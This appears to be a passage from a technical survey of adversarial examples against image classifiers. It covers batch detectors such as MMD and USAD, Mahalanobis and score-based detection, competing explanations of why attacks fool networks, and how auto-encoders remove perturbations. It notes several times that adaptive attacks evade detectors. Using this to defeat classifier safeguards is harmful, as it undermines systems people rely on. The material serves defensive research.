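If the first two averages are both 0.6 and the third is 0.5, MMD² is 0.2. If both batches come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and MMD² close to zero. The test reports a difference if MMD² is larger than, say, 95% of the values computed from random splits of the pooled images.

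In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works with small batches. They attacked a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 4, and allowed false alarms on 5% of clean batches. Gao and colleagues' test, which computes similarity from the classifier's features, detected 83% of batches of 50 attacked images but only 29% of batches of 10.

Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks can change how widely features are spread without moving their average much, and that maximum mean discrepancy is not sensitive enough to such changes. They proposed two other statistics. Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the two batches in feature space. With the Gaussian kernel they used, any image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread of a batch is

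V = 1 − (average similarity of two different images in the batch)

and the statistic is (V_clean − V_incoming)². If the average similarity is 0.40 in the clean batch and 0.25 in the incoming one, the spreads are 0.60 and 0.75, and the statistic is 0.0225.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image several times and records how the image's features change. It then compares the patterns of change between the two batches. The idea is that attacked images lie close to the boundary between two labels, where features should be less stable. USAD combines both statistics, accounting for their correlation on clean images.

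| Statistic | 10 attacked images | 50 attacked images | 10 attacked and 40 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Gao and colleagues | 29% | 83% | 5% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 49% | 100% | 7% |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 35% |

The last column is closest to what a system would face if only some of its users were attackers. At 5%, Gao and colleagues' test is no better than chance. Combining the statistics does worse here than variance discrepancy alone, which suggests that the covariance part mostly adds noise when few images are attacked. However, variance discrepancy is much easier to evade. Its detection rate for batches of 10 fell from 100% to 19% against an attack designed to avoid it.

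USAD detected essentially all batches of 50 attacked images at budgets of 4 or more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This held for five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

None of this requires the attacked images to have low density. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the incoming images can also raise an alarm.

The features also come from the layer just before the output of the classifier under attack. An attack can change the label only by changing these features, so a difference in their distribution is much less surprising than a difference in the distribution of pixels. The feature difference is useful for detecting adversarial images but gives little independent evidence that they are improbable as photographs.

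### Other distances in feature space

Some detectors do estimate a density, but for features. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features z are from the average μ of clean images and takes their normal variation into account:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 in the first gives D² = 1, while the same deviation in the second gives D² = 100, because clean images almost never differ that much in the second feature.

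If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the Mahalanobis distance is closely related to their log-density:

−2 log p(z) = D²(z) + ln|Σ| + constant

When there are several classes, Zhang and colleagues calculate the distance to each and use the smallest. This leaves out ln|Σ|, which can differ between classes, so the ranking doesn't follow the density exactly. They also use robust estimates of μ and Σ. One is calculated from only the subset of clean examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, so that a few contaminated examples can't distort the result. They then train a simple classifier to separate clean from adversarial examples by this distance, so unlike the p-value of Song and colleagues, the method needs adversarial examples to set its threshold.

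Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, found that attacks meant only to change the label also raise a contrastive loss. This loss measures how consistent a network's features are across versions of an image made by cropping it and changing its colours. It is low if the versions' features are more similar to one another than to those of other images. Mao and colleagues computed the loss with a small network that takes the classifier's own features as input, so it too may reflect disturbed features rather than an improbable image.

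### Scores and diffusion models

The score of an image is the gradient of its log-density, ∇ₓ log p(x). It points in the direction in which the image would become more probable most quickly, and its length gives the steepness of the log-density at that point. In the simplified Gaussian model, with average image m, the score is

∇ₓ log p(x) = −(x − m) / σ²

In that model, clean images are about 1.11 units from the average and attacked images about 2.06. With σ = 0.02, the score therefore has a length of about 2,800 for clean images and 5,200 for attacked ones. A detector could use this difference without calculating the density.

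For real images, a diffusion model can supply an estimate. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, so they contain a network trained to remove noise. If D(x) is the output of an ideal noise remover for an image x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, then

score at x = (D(x) − x) / s²

This is the score of the distribution of noisy images, which approaches the score of the distribution of clean images as the noise level s gets smaller. The further the network moves an image, the steeper the log-density is at that image.

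However, the score measures steepness rather than density. In a distribution with one high peak and one low peak, the score is zero at the top of both, although the densities differ. A long score therefore suggests that more probable images are close by, but doesn't show how probable the image itself is.

Zhou and colleagues mention EPS-AD, a diffusion-based detector that doesn't depend on a particular classifier or type of attack. They describe it as vulnerable to defence-aware attacks that also use diffusion models. They did not compare its detection rate directly with USAD's, because EPS-AD judges each image separately and doesn't explicitly control the rate of false alarms.

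## Why an improbable input gets a wrong label

Training a classifier means reducing its average loss over the training distribution p:

average loss = ∫ p(x) L(x) dx

Here L(x) is the loss on image x. Where p(x) is close to zero, even a large loss hardly changes the average loss. Two classifiers can therefore agree on almost every natural image and still give opposite labels to improbable ones. Covariate shift explains why labels are unreliable in a low-density region, but not why we should expect them to be wrong.

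A classifier that guessed on improbable CIFAR-10 images would get about 10% right, because there are ten classes. The ResNet that Song and colleagues attacked got 0% right under the strongest attacks. An attacker chooses each image to fool the classifier, so accuracy can fall below chance, but only if the classifier's output varies a lot within the perturbation budget. A full explanation has to cover why the output varies so much and along which directions.

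### Random noise is improbable but mostly harmless

In the tests by Song and colleagues described earlier, adding a random whole number between −8 and 8 to every colour value raised the number of images above 4.5 bits per dimension from 175 to 9,874 out of 10,000. The ResNet's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. Even if it classified all 126 of the more probable noisy images correctly, it must have classified at least 8,604 of the 9,874 improbable ones correctly, or 87%.

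The table shows the ResNet's accuracy at three budgets.

| Budget | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| 8 | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 76% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing noise and attacks at equal budgets is slightly unfair, because noise with a budget of 8 changes a colour value by 4.9 levels (root mean square), whereas the gradient-sign attack changes nearly every value by the full 8. But noise with a budget of 16 changes values by 9.5 levels, and the ResNet still labelled 76% of the images with this noise correctly.

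The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 7% with a budget of only 2. Noise with a budget of 16 does far less harm, even though it makes images far less probable. In the Gaussian calculation above, the average fall in log-density grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so this noise would lower log-density at least 22 times as much as the attack.

### A classifier built to fail on noise

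Song and colleagues reply that the data do not guarantee robustness to noise. To show this, they define a new classifier that gives the ResNet's label to any image with fewer than 4.5 bits per dimension and a random label to any other image. Its expected accuracy is:

clean images: 92% × 9,825/10,000 + 10% × 175/10,000 ≈ 90.6%

noisy images: 87.3% × 126/10,000 + 10% × 9,874/10,000 ≈ 11.0%

These calculations assume that the ResNet is equally accurate on both sides of the cut-off, but the result hardly depends on that. Without that assumption, the new classifier would still get at least 90.4% of clean images and at most 11.1% of noisy images right.

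A classifier can therefore do almost as well as the ResNet on natural images but still fail on nearly all noisy ones. So the ResNet's robustness to noise must come from its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour one solution among many that fit the training images about equally well.

This fairly defends the claim that low density leaves room for mistakes. But if inductive bias determines what the ResNet does with improbable noisy images, it also determines what the ResNet does with improbable attacked ones. Low density then can't explain why the ResNet labels the noisy images correctly but not the attacked ones. We still need to know which improbable directions fool real classifiers, and the constructed classifier can't show this because Song and colleagues built it to fail in all of them.

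### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are too linear to resist adversarial perturbations. A simple case shows how this could explain the difference between attacks and noise. Suppose a classifier computes a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and chooses one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose also that all n = 3,072 weights have the same size m and differ only in sign. A gradient-sign attack shifts every colour value by δ in whichever direction moves the score the wrong way. All the contributions add up, and the score changes by nmδ. If coin tosses decide the directions instead, most contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by only √n · mδ. The attack is √3,072, or about 55, times as effective.

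Both perturbations lower the density equally in the Gaussian calculation, but a linear score responds very differently to them.

Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for the linear account is that attacks designed for linear models work on deep networks. Besides the gradient-sign attack, they found that rotating an image by a small angle in the direction of the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples. One network mislabelled 89.4% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. This high confidence fits the linear account, in which the score keeps growing as the image moves along the gradient, even where there was no training data. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, we might expect the network to be unsure.

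The linear account is not strictly true. If a network were exactly linear within the budget, no attack could beat a single gradient-sign step. Salvatore and colleagues point out that iterative attacks work much better, as the table above also shows. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into regions and the output is exactly linear within each. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its gradient-sign version would lie in the same region. They did not, and there was significantly more non-linearity in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. However, the cancellation argument only requires the score to rise fairly steadily, which it can still do across many regions.

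Linearity adds to the density account by explaining which directions matter, but it is also a rival explanation of why the classifier is fooled. A linear score is equally steep at common and rare images. If linearity is the cause, attacked images are improbable only as a side effect, and the classifier would be fooled whether or not it had seen similar images.

### Weights that training never changes

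One theory does derive steep slopes from missing data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a small network with m hidden units:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

The sign of N(x) gives the label, and training adjusts only the weight vectors wᵢ. All the training images lie in a flat subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, so they never vary in the ℓ directions perpendicular to P.

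1. Each training step changes wᵢ by adding multiples of training images.
2. Those images lie in P, so the change also lies in P.
3. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value.
4. That part has no effect on clean images, because its dot product with anything in P is zero.
5. It does have an effect once a perturbation moves the image out of P.

Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the slope of N perpendicular to P is at least √(kℓ / 2md), where k is the number of hidden units that are active for the image. For 784-pixel digits in a ten-dimensional subspace, with half the units active, the bound is about 0.5. Random noise would still change N's output very little, because it would be spread over 774 perpendicular directions and only a small part of it would point in the steep direction.

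They also prove that moving along a single line can change the label of any image in P, although the distance required depends on the image. This proof needs many more perpendicular directions than hidden units. I calculate from their condition, ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), that it would cover a network with only three hidden units for the digits above. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments suggest that the effect is more general. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When the first layer started with smaller random weights, unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations to succeed, but attacks restricted to the 32 dimensions were almost unaffected.

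L² regularisation, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, should also help. After T steps with step size η and strength λ, it multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. But ordinary settings can be much too weak. The MNIST classifier in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* was trained for about 12,000 steps with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, which would shrink leftover weights by about 1%.

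This theory complements the density account better than linearity does, because it explains how a lack of training data in some directions can produce a steep slope there. Real images fit its assumptions only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but clean images still vary a little along the others, so training does change the weights there.

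Transfer is a bigger problem for this explanation, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Leftover weights are random, so two networks with independent starting weights should be vulnerable in unrelated directions, and an attack on one should have little effect on the other. Leftover weights therefore can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

### The dimpled manifold model

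Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel had earlier proposed a similar picture for curved manifolds, the dimpled manifold model. In this model, the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's label changes) moves very close to the data manifold early in training. Training then slowly bends the boundary into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of another. The dimples can be shallow if the classifier's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. An image then has to move only slightly off the manifold to get a different label.

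Shamir and colleagues saw both phases directly in small artificial datasets. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling. The ResNet50 result is weaker evidence because the distance was already quite small before training.

They also used auto-encoders to approximate the manifold around each image and split adversarial perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The first two columns of figures below are converted from their average length ratios. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results each cover two classes.

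| Dataset | On-manifold share of random noise (squared length) | On-manifold share of attack (squared length) | On-manifold share of attack's effect | Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% | 5.7 times |

Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed perturbations only 1–3% longer than unrestricted attacks did, so the off-manifold part of a perturbation accounts for nearly all of its effect. But random noise is also almost entirely off-manifold, and on MNIST and ImageNet it is even more so than the attacks. Being off the manifold therefore can't explain why attacks are more harmful than random noise.

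A linear score would give much the same results. If a perturbation follows the gradient of such a score, its on-manifold component accounts for the same share of the effect as of the squared length. Attacks restricted to the manifold would then need to be about 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long as unrestricted ones, close to the measured values. The dimpled manifold model could explain why slopes off the manifold are steep, but we still need the cancellation argument to explain why noise has so little effect.

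The model is compatible with low density, since its adversarial examples lie just off the manifold. But it doesn't yet explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues call the main open problem. They hope the shape of the manifold, which is the same for all classifiers, will help explain transfer.

### Features that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise because classifiers learn non-robust features from natural images. These features are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

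Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, give formal definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function h that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · h(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if this remains true, perhaps with a smaller positive number γ, after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

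E[min over δ of y · h(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a small, deliberate change to the input can reverse its prediction. Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint pattern that makes each of its 3,072 colour values 2 levels lighter or darker, and every dog photograph contains the reverse pattern. The values also vary independently for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Let h be the average agreement between an image and the cat pattern. It averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 20/√3,072, or 0.36, so it identifies the class almost perfectly, though nobody could see the pattern. An attack that can change each colour value by up to 8 levels can move h for a cat from +2 to −6. Random noise within the same limit typically moves h by about 0.09.

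Ilyas and colleagues tested their account with an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe in a simplified form, with cats and guacamole as the two classes:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled images.
2. Perturb every training image so that this network gives it the other label.
3. Train a new network on the perturbed images only, with these wrong labels.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

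In the new network's training data, everything that looked like a cat had the label "guacamole", and everything that looked like guacamole had the label "cat". Yet the network labelled a significant fraction of ordinary cat images as cats. It is hard to see how it could have learned this from the perturbed images if the perturbations had only moved them into regions where a classifier's output is arbitrary.

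Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves cats down and guacamole up, each by 2ε. To fit the wrong labels, the second network has to put its boundary in the same place, midway between the original and perturbed images, so it labels the original images correctly.

They consider the two accounts complementary and link non-robust features to off-manifold directions. But the accounts differ over whether clean images vary along the directions that attacks use. If these directions are exactly perpendicular to the manifold, clean images don't vary along them, so the directions carry no information about the labels. If the directions contain non-robust features, clean images must vary along them at least slightly, in a way that depends on the class.

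The transfer of adversarial examples between networks favours the feature account, because networks trained on similar data can learn the same features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several groups published comments on the experiments in the journal *Distill*, and that even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the results. It also discusses whether the features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. Either kind could fool a classifier if the feature predicts the labels in the training data.

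The feature account doesn't require adversarial examples to have low density. In the cat and dog example, an attack with a budget of 4 would move a cat from +2 to −2, the usual value for a dog. If cat and dog images differed in no other way, the result would be an ordinary dog image. But real photographs also have robust features, such as the animal's shape. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversarial example keeps the robust features of its original class but has the non-robust features of another. If natural images rarely combine the two, adversarial examples should be improbable. They would then really have low density, but the wrong label would come from something the classifier had learned, not from a gap in its training.

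### High dimensions and the regions assigned to each class

Another group of theories attributes adversarial examples to the number of dimensions. For some distributions in high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that contains a non-negligible share of the probability. If a classifier mislabels such a region, nearly every image is close to a mislabeled one. This explanation applies to images of ordinary density, so it competes with the density account.

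*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) extends these arguments to targeted attacks. It reports experimental evidence that dimensionality matters, but finds that key assumptions of the existing theories do not hold in practice. It concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone may not be enough to explain adversarial examples.

Salvatore and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to each class. They argue that this region extends in almost every direction, so an image of any other class must be close to it. This would complement the density account by showing that a standard classifier assigns confident labels almost everywhere that it has no data.

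The evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers with different levels of resistance to attacks. In more robust classifiers, these regions had a lower participation ratio, which measures how many directions a set of images varies along. The ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the ratio of about 10 for natural images. Random static also had to be changed more to reach the regions with lower ratios.

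These two measurements are not independent, because the sample images from each region all started as static. If static needs only a small change to reach a region, the resulting images will vary in almost as many directions as the static did, so a short distance makes a high ratio more likely.

They also calculated how far a random point would be from a region simplified to an ellipsoid. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the expected squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072 directions. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid would be about four times as far away as an attack could reach.

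## How an auto-encoder trained on clean images changes an unfamiliar input

An auto-encoder passes every input through a limited code. If the code can express only the variation found in clean images, the output can't contain an adversarial perturbation, and it should be closer to a clean image than the input was. This argument doesn't depend on why the classifier is fooled, but it relies on two assumptions that training doesn't guarantee: that the code can't express the perturbation, and that the network works as intended on inputs unlike its training data.

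### Perturbations as unknown patterns

Medical researchers use auto-encoders in much the same way to find lesions. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, describe an abnormal scan as a healthy scan x plus a lesion δ. Ideally, an auto-encoder trained only on healthy scans would meet two conditions:

r(x) ≈ x and r(x + δ) ≈ x

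Here r(x) = g(f(x)) is the auto-encoder's output. If both conditions hold, the output for the abnormal scan is its healthy version, and the difference between input and output is the lesion. The same applies to an adversarial example if x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation.

Training rewards only the first condition, so the second must come from the limits on the code. Suppose someone adds faint grey specks to a 7 and gives the image to the auto-encoder from the first section, which has a 30-number code. Clean digits never vary in this way, so using part of the code for specks would not have lowered the training error. As a result, none of the 30 numbers records specks, and the decoder turns those numbers into pen strokes on a black background. The specks can still shift the numbers slightly, so the output may be a slightly thicker or more slanted 7.

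*Nowhere to Hide* (2022) bases a detector on this idea. The paper concludes that a large perturbation should cause a large reconstruction error and that the auto-encoder should filter out a small perturbation as if it were noise.

*The model is the message* (2025) describes an auto-encoder that was trained on photographs taken on Mars and then given a picture of a sunflower. Its output kept most of the picture's brightness, contrast and separate forms, but in the colours of the Martian photographs. The network could reproduce the sunflower's unfamiliar shape, probably because edges and shading are common to both kinds of picture. An auto-encoder may therefore reproduce an unfamiliar image quite well if it can build the image from familiar parts.

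### A linear auto-encoder

We can calculate exactly what happens if the encoder and decoder are linear, meaning that they only compute weighted sums and add constants. The result depends on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

The linear auto-encoder that minimizes squared error with a code of d numbers projects every image onto the first d principal directions. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates a proof of this for a code of one number, which holds for any distribution of data. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, points out that the trained weights span the same subspace as the principal directions but need not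 equal them. The subspace is enough to determine the output.

If m is the average image and P the projection onto the subspace, then

r(x) = m + P(x − m)

and for an attacked image

r(x + δ) = r(x) + Pδ

The output contains the part of the perturbation that lies in the subspace and none of the rest.

Suppose images have three pixels, and all three are equally bright in every clean image. The auto-encoder needs only one number to encode such an image, and it outputs the average brightness for each pixel. If an attack changes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), the average stays the same and the output is the original image. If the attack produces (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), the average rises to 0.533, and every output pixel takes that value. The auto-encoder keeps only the part of this perturbation that is in the direction in which clean images vary, which accounts for one-ninth of its squared length.

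Photographs fit a subspace only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. Suppose a linear auto-encoder uses those 216 directions, each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, and a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 has no preferred direction. The auto-encoder would remove 93% of the perturbation's squared length, but also 5% of the variance of clean images, mostly fine detail. The average squared error would be about 9.6 for clean photographs and 12.4 for attacked ones, so the typical distance between input and output would grow by only 14%. The amount of fine detail probably varies between photographs by much more than this. An auto-encoder can therefore remove most of a perturbation even when its reconstruction error is of little use for detecting the attack.

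### The denoising auto-encoder and the score

A linear auto-encoder projects every image onto the same flat subspace. A denoising auto-encoder can suppress different directions at different images, which suits a curved manifold better. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that if the training noise is Gaussian with a small variance σ², then ideally

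r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇ₓ log p(x)

The right-hand side is σ² times the score, so the auto-encoder moves an input towards more probable images.

Hyvärinen (2024), in *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising*, gives a short proof of an exact version:

1. Training takes a clean image x, adds Gaussian noise to get a noisy image y, and minimises the average of ‖r(y) − x‖².
2. The guess with the smallest average squared error is always the mean. For each y, the best output is therefore the mean of the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call this the posterior mean, E[x | y].
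3. The density of noisy images is p_σ(y) = ∫ φ(y − x) p(x) dx, where φ is the density of the noise.
4. The gradient of φ(y − x) with respect to y is φ(y − x)(x − y)/σ². Therefore ∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) φ(y − x) p(x) dx.
5. Dividing both sides by p_σ(y) gives ∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/σ².

Rearranging the last line gives the ideal output:

r(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

This is Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Robbins credited to Maurice Tweedie in 1956, according to *Tweedie Calculus* (2026). Solving it for the score gives the method described earlier for estimating a score with a diffusion model.

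The exact version holds at any noise level, but it uses the blurred density p_σ instead of p. Alain and Bengio's approximation is its limit for small noise.

Both versions assume squared error, Gaussian noise, unlimited training data, perfect training and a network flexible enough to represent the ideal function. Alain and Bengio also require p(x) to be nonzero, and how small the noise must be can vary between images. If natural images lay on an infinitely thin manifold, p(x) would be zero at every adversarial example off it, and the approximation would not apply there. The exact version would still apply, because the blurred density is positive everywhere.

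Tweedie's formula gives the ideal auto-encoder's output for any input, including an adversarial one. But the output is the best guess at the original image only if random Gaussian noise corrupted the image. An attacker chooses the perturbation, so the output may be a poor guess when the input is adversarial.

Alain and Bengio also showed that, for small noise, denoising training is nearly equivalent to minimising

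E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r/∂x‖²]

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error on clean images. The second penalises the output's sensitivity to changes in the input. The network can reduce the second term, while barely increasing the first, by making its output insensitive to changes in directions in which clean images hardly vary. If the output were also insensitive to changes along the manifold, different clean images would produce the same output, and the first term would rise. PCA is the extreme case, in which the output changes as much as the input in some directions and not at all in the others.

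The proofs cover auto-encoders trained with random noise or with an explicit penalty of this kind. Alain and Bengio believe that other auto-encoders with a similar constraint behave roughly the same way, but didn't prove it.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose clean points follow a Gaussian distribution centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second. They form a long, thin band, so the first coordinate runs along the manifold and the second leads off it. We train a denoising auto-encoder with a noise variance of 0.01. For Gaussian data, the ideal auto-encoder multiplies each coordinate by

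clean variance / (clean variance + noise variance)

This is 1/1.01, or 0.990, for the first coordinate and 0.0001/0.0101, or 0.0099, for the second.

An attack now moves the clean point (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0.1), the same distance along the band as away from it. The output is

(0.6 × 0.990, 0.1 × 0.0099) ≈ (0.594, 0.001)

The auto-encoder has removed 99% of the off-manifold change but has left the on-manifold change almost intact. The attack lowered the log-density by about 50 nats, nearly all through the second coordinate, so the output is almost as probable as the original point. The auto-encoder has corrected the label if the error came from the second coordinate, but the output still gets the wrong label if the classifier changes its label where the first coordinate reaches 0.55.

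For the clean point, the output is (0.495, 0) and the reconstruction error is 0.005. For the attacked point, the error is 0.099, about 20 times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates the contrast, because (0.5, 0) lies exactly in the middle of the band. The root-mean-square error over all clean points is 0.014, and the attacked point's error is about 7 times that.

The small-noise approximation fails here. At the attacked point, the second component of the clean distribution's score is −0.1/0.0001, or −1,000. Multiplying by the noise variance, 0.01, gives a step of −10, which would put the output at about −9.9, far past the other side of the band. The approximation holds only when the noise variance is much smaller than 0.0001, but an auto-encoder trained with so little noise removes almost nothing.

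| Noise variance | Output for (0.6, 0.1) | Off-manifold change removed | Error relative to typical clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | (0.600, 0.099) | 1% | 10 times |
| 0.0001 | (0.600, 0.050) | 50% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | (0.594, 0.001) | 99% | 7 times |
| 1 | (0.300, 0.000) | over 99.9% | 0.6 times |

The auto-encoder repairs the point only if the training noise is larger than the thickness of the band but smaller than its length. With a noise variance of 1, it also halves the first coordinate of every clean point, so the attacked point has a smaller error than a typical clean one. Detection works even with very little noise, as long as the network is close to ideal and we can measure tiny errors accurately. Photographs vary by very different amounts in different directions, so no single noise level will remove every perturbation and keep all the natural detail.

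### Small errors at improbable points

If Alain and Bengio's formula holds, the reconstruction error is σ² times the length of the score, so, like the score, it measures how steep the log-density is rather than the density itself. Earlier researchers had interpreted the error as an energy, meaning the negative log-density up to a constant.

In the Gaussian example, the points (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) have the same density, but with a noise variance of 0.000001, the auto-encoder moves the second about 99 times as far. Its reconstruction error is much more sensitive to unusual changes off the manifold than to those along it.

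The score is also zero at the bottom of a valley in the density. Suppose a clean value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the noise variance is 0.25. The ideal output for an input y is then tanh(4y). An input of 0 gives an output of 0, the average of the two equally likely clean values, so its reconstruction error is zero even though no clean value is near 0. The clean value 1 gives 0.9993, so a detector based on reconstruction error would rate 0 as slightly more normal than 1.

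Such points are unstable. An input of 0.1 gives 0.38, which is much closer to 1, so a perturbed input has to be near the bottom of the valley to get a low error. A small perturbation of a clean image is unlikely to reach such a point by accident, but an attacker who knows the auto-encoder could search for one.

Alain and Bengio found the same pattern in a trained network. They generated 10,000 points along a spiral in two dimensions and trained a denoising auto-encoder on them with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The shifts r(x) − x pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral and were close to zero on the arms, as the theory predicts. The shifts were also close to zero halfway between two arms. Alain and Bengio trained the network several times and selected two of the most visually appealing results, so the plots are not typical.

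Far from the training data, a real network may not follow the formula. In another spiral experiment, Alain and Bengio used so little noise that the network was trained on almost no inputs beyond the spiral's immediate surroundings. It worked well near the spiral, but its shifts further away were very wrong. They warn that such errors can create a false attractor, a point with no data nearby to which the auto-encoder moves surrounding inputs. More noise usually prevents this, but it also blurs the density the network learns.

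Random noise samples the area around an image less thoroughly in high dimensions. Suppose the training noise has a standard deviation of 8/255 for each of 3,072 colour values. A noisy image is then typically 1.74 units from the clean one, which is as far as an attack can move it by changing each value by up to 8/255. But the noise is spread over all 3,072 directions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.03 units in any one direction chosen in advance. The attack can move it 55 times as far in a single direction. The auto-encoder will therefore almost never receive a training image that resembles an attacked one, even if it receives millions that are equally far from the clean image. Whether it removes the perturbation depends on how it generalizes, just as the classifier's response depends on how the classifier generalizes.

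### Faithful copies of unfamiliar inputs

An auto-encoder can also fail by copying the perturbation along with the rest of the input. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) raises this objection to ordinary auto-encoders. They are trained to reproduce the input as faithfully as possible, so they are not guaranteed to remove a perturbation.

The probabilities in a density model have to add up to 1, so it can't assign a high density everywhere. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) points out that an auto-encoder has no such restriction, because a low reconstruction error in one place doesn't require a high error anywhere else. The paper uses the term "outlier reconstruction" for the accurate reproduction of abnormal inputs, and shows that it can happen even when the network doesn't copy every input. To prevent this, the paper turns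 the auto-encoder into a density model by using the reconstruction error as an energy, so that training also raises the error away from the data.

Researchers disagree about how often auto-encoders learn to copy everything, a failure called the identity shortcut. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) cites You and colleagues, who found that several common types of network tend to do this. *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) also reports that networks sometimes reproduce abnormal patterns perfectly.

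Cai and colleagues reply that a narrow code rules out the shortcut. In their networks, a linear layer reduces D features to d numbers and another expands them back to D. They prove that these two layers can't reproduce every set of features if d is less than D/2. In fact, this is true for any d below D, because two linear layers with only d numbers between them can preserve at most d independent directions.

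But this doesn't stop an auto-encoder from copying a particular unfamiliar image. Cai and colleagues found lesions in the outputs of networks with narrow codes, and attribute this to the networks' ability to generalize. They argue that the code should have just enough capacity for healthy scans, leaving none for lesions. To test this, they varied the size of the code and measured how often a randomly chosen abnormal scan had a larger error than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would give 50%. RSNA and VinDr-CXR contain chest X-rays, and the other two datasets contain brain scans.

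| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 72.8% |

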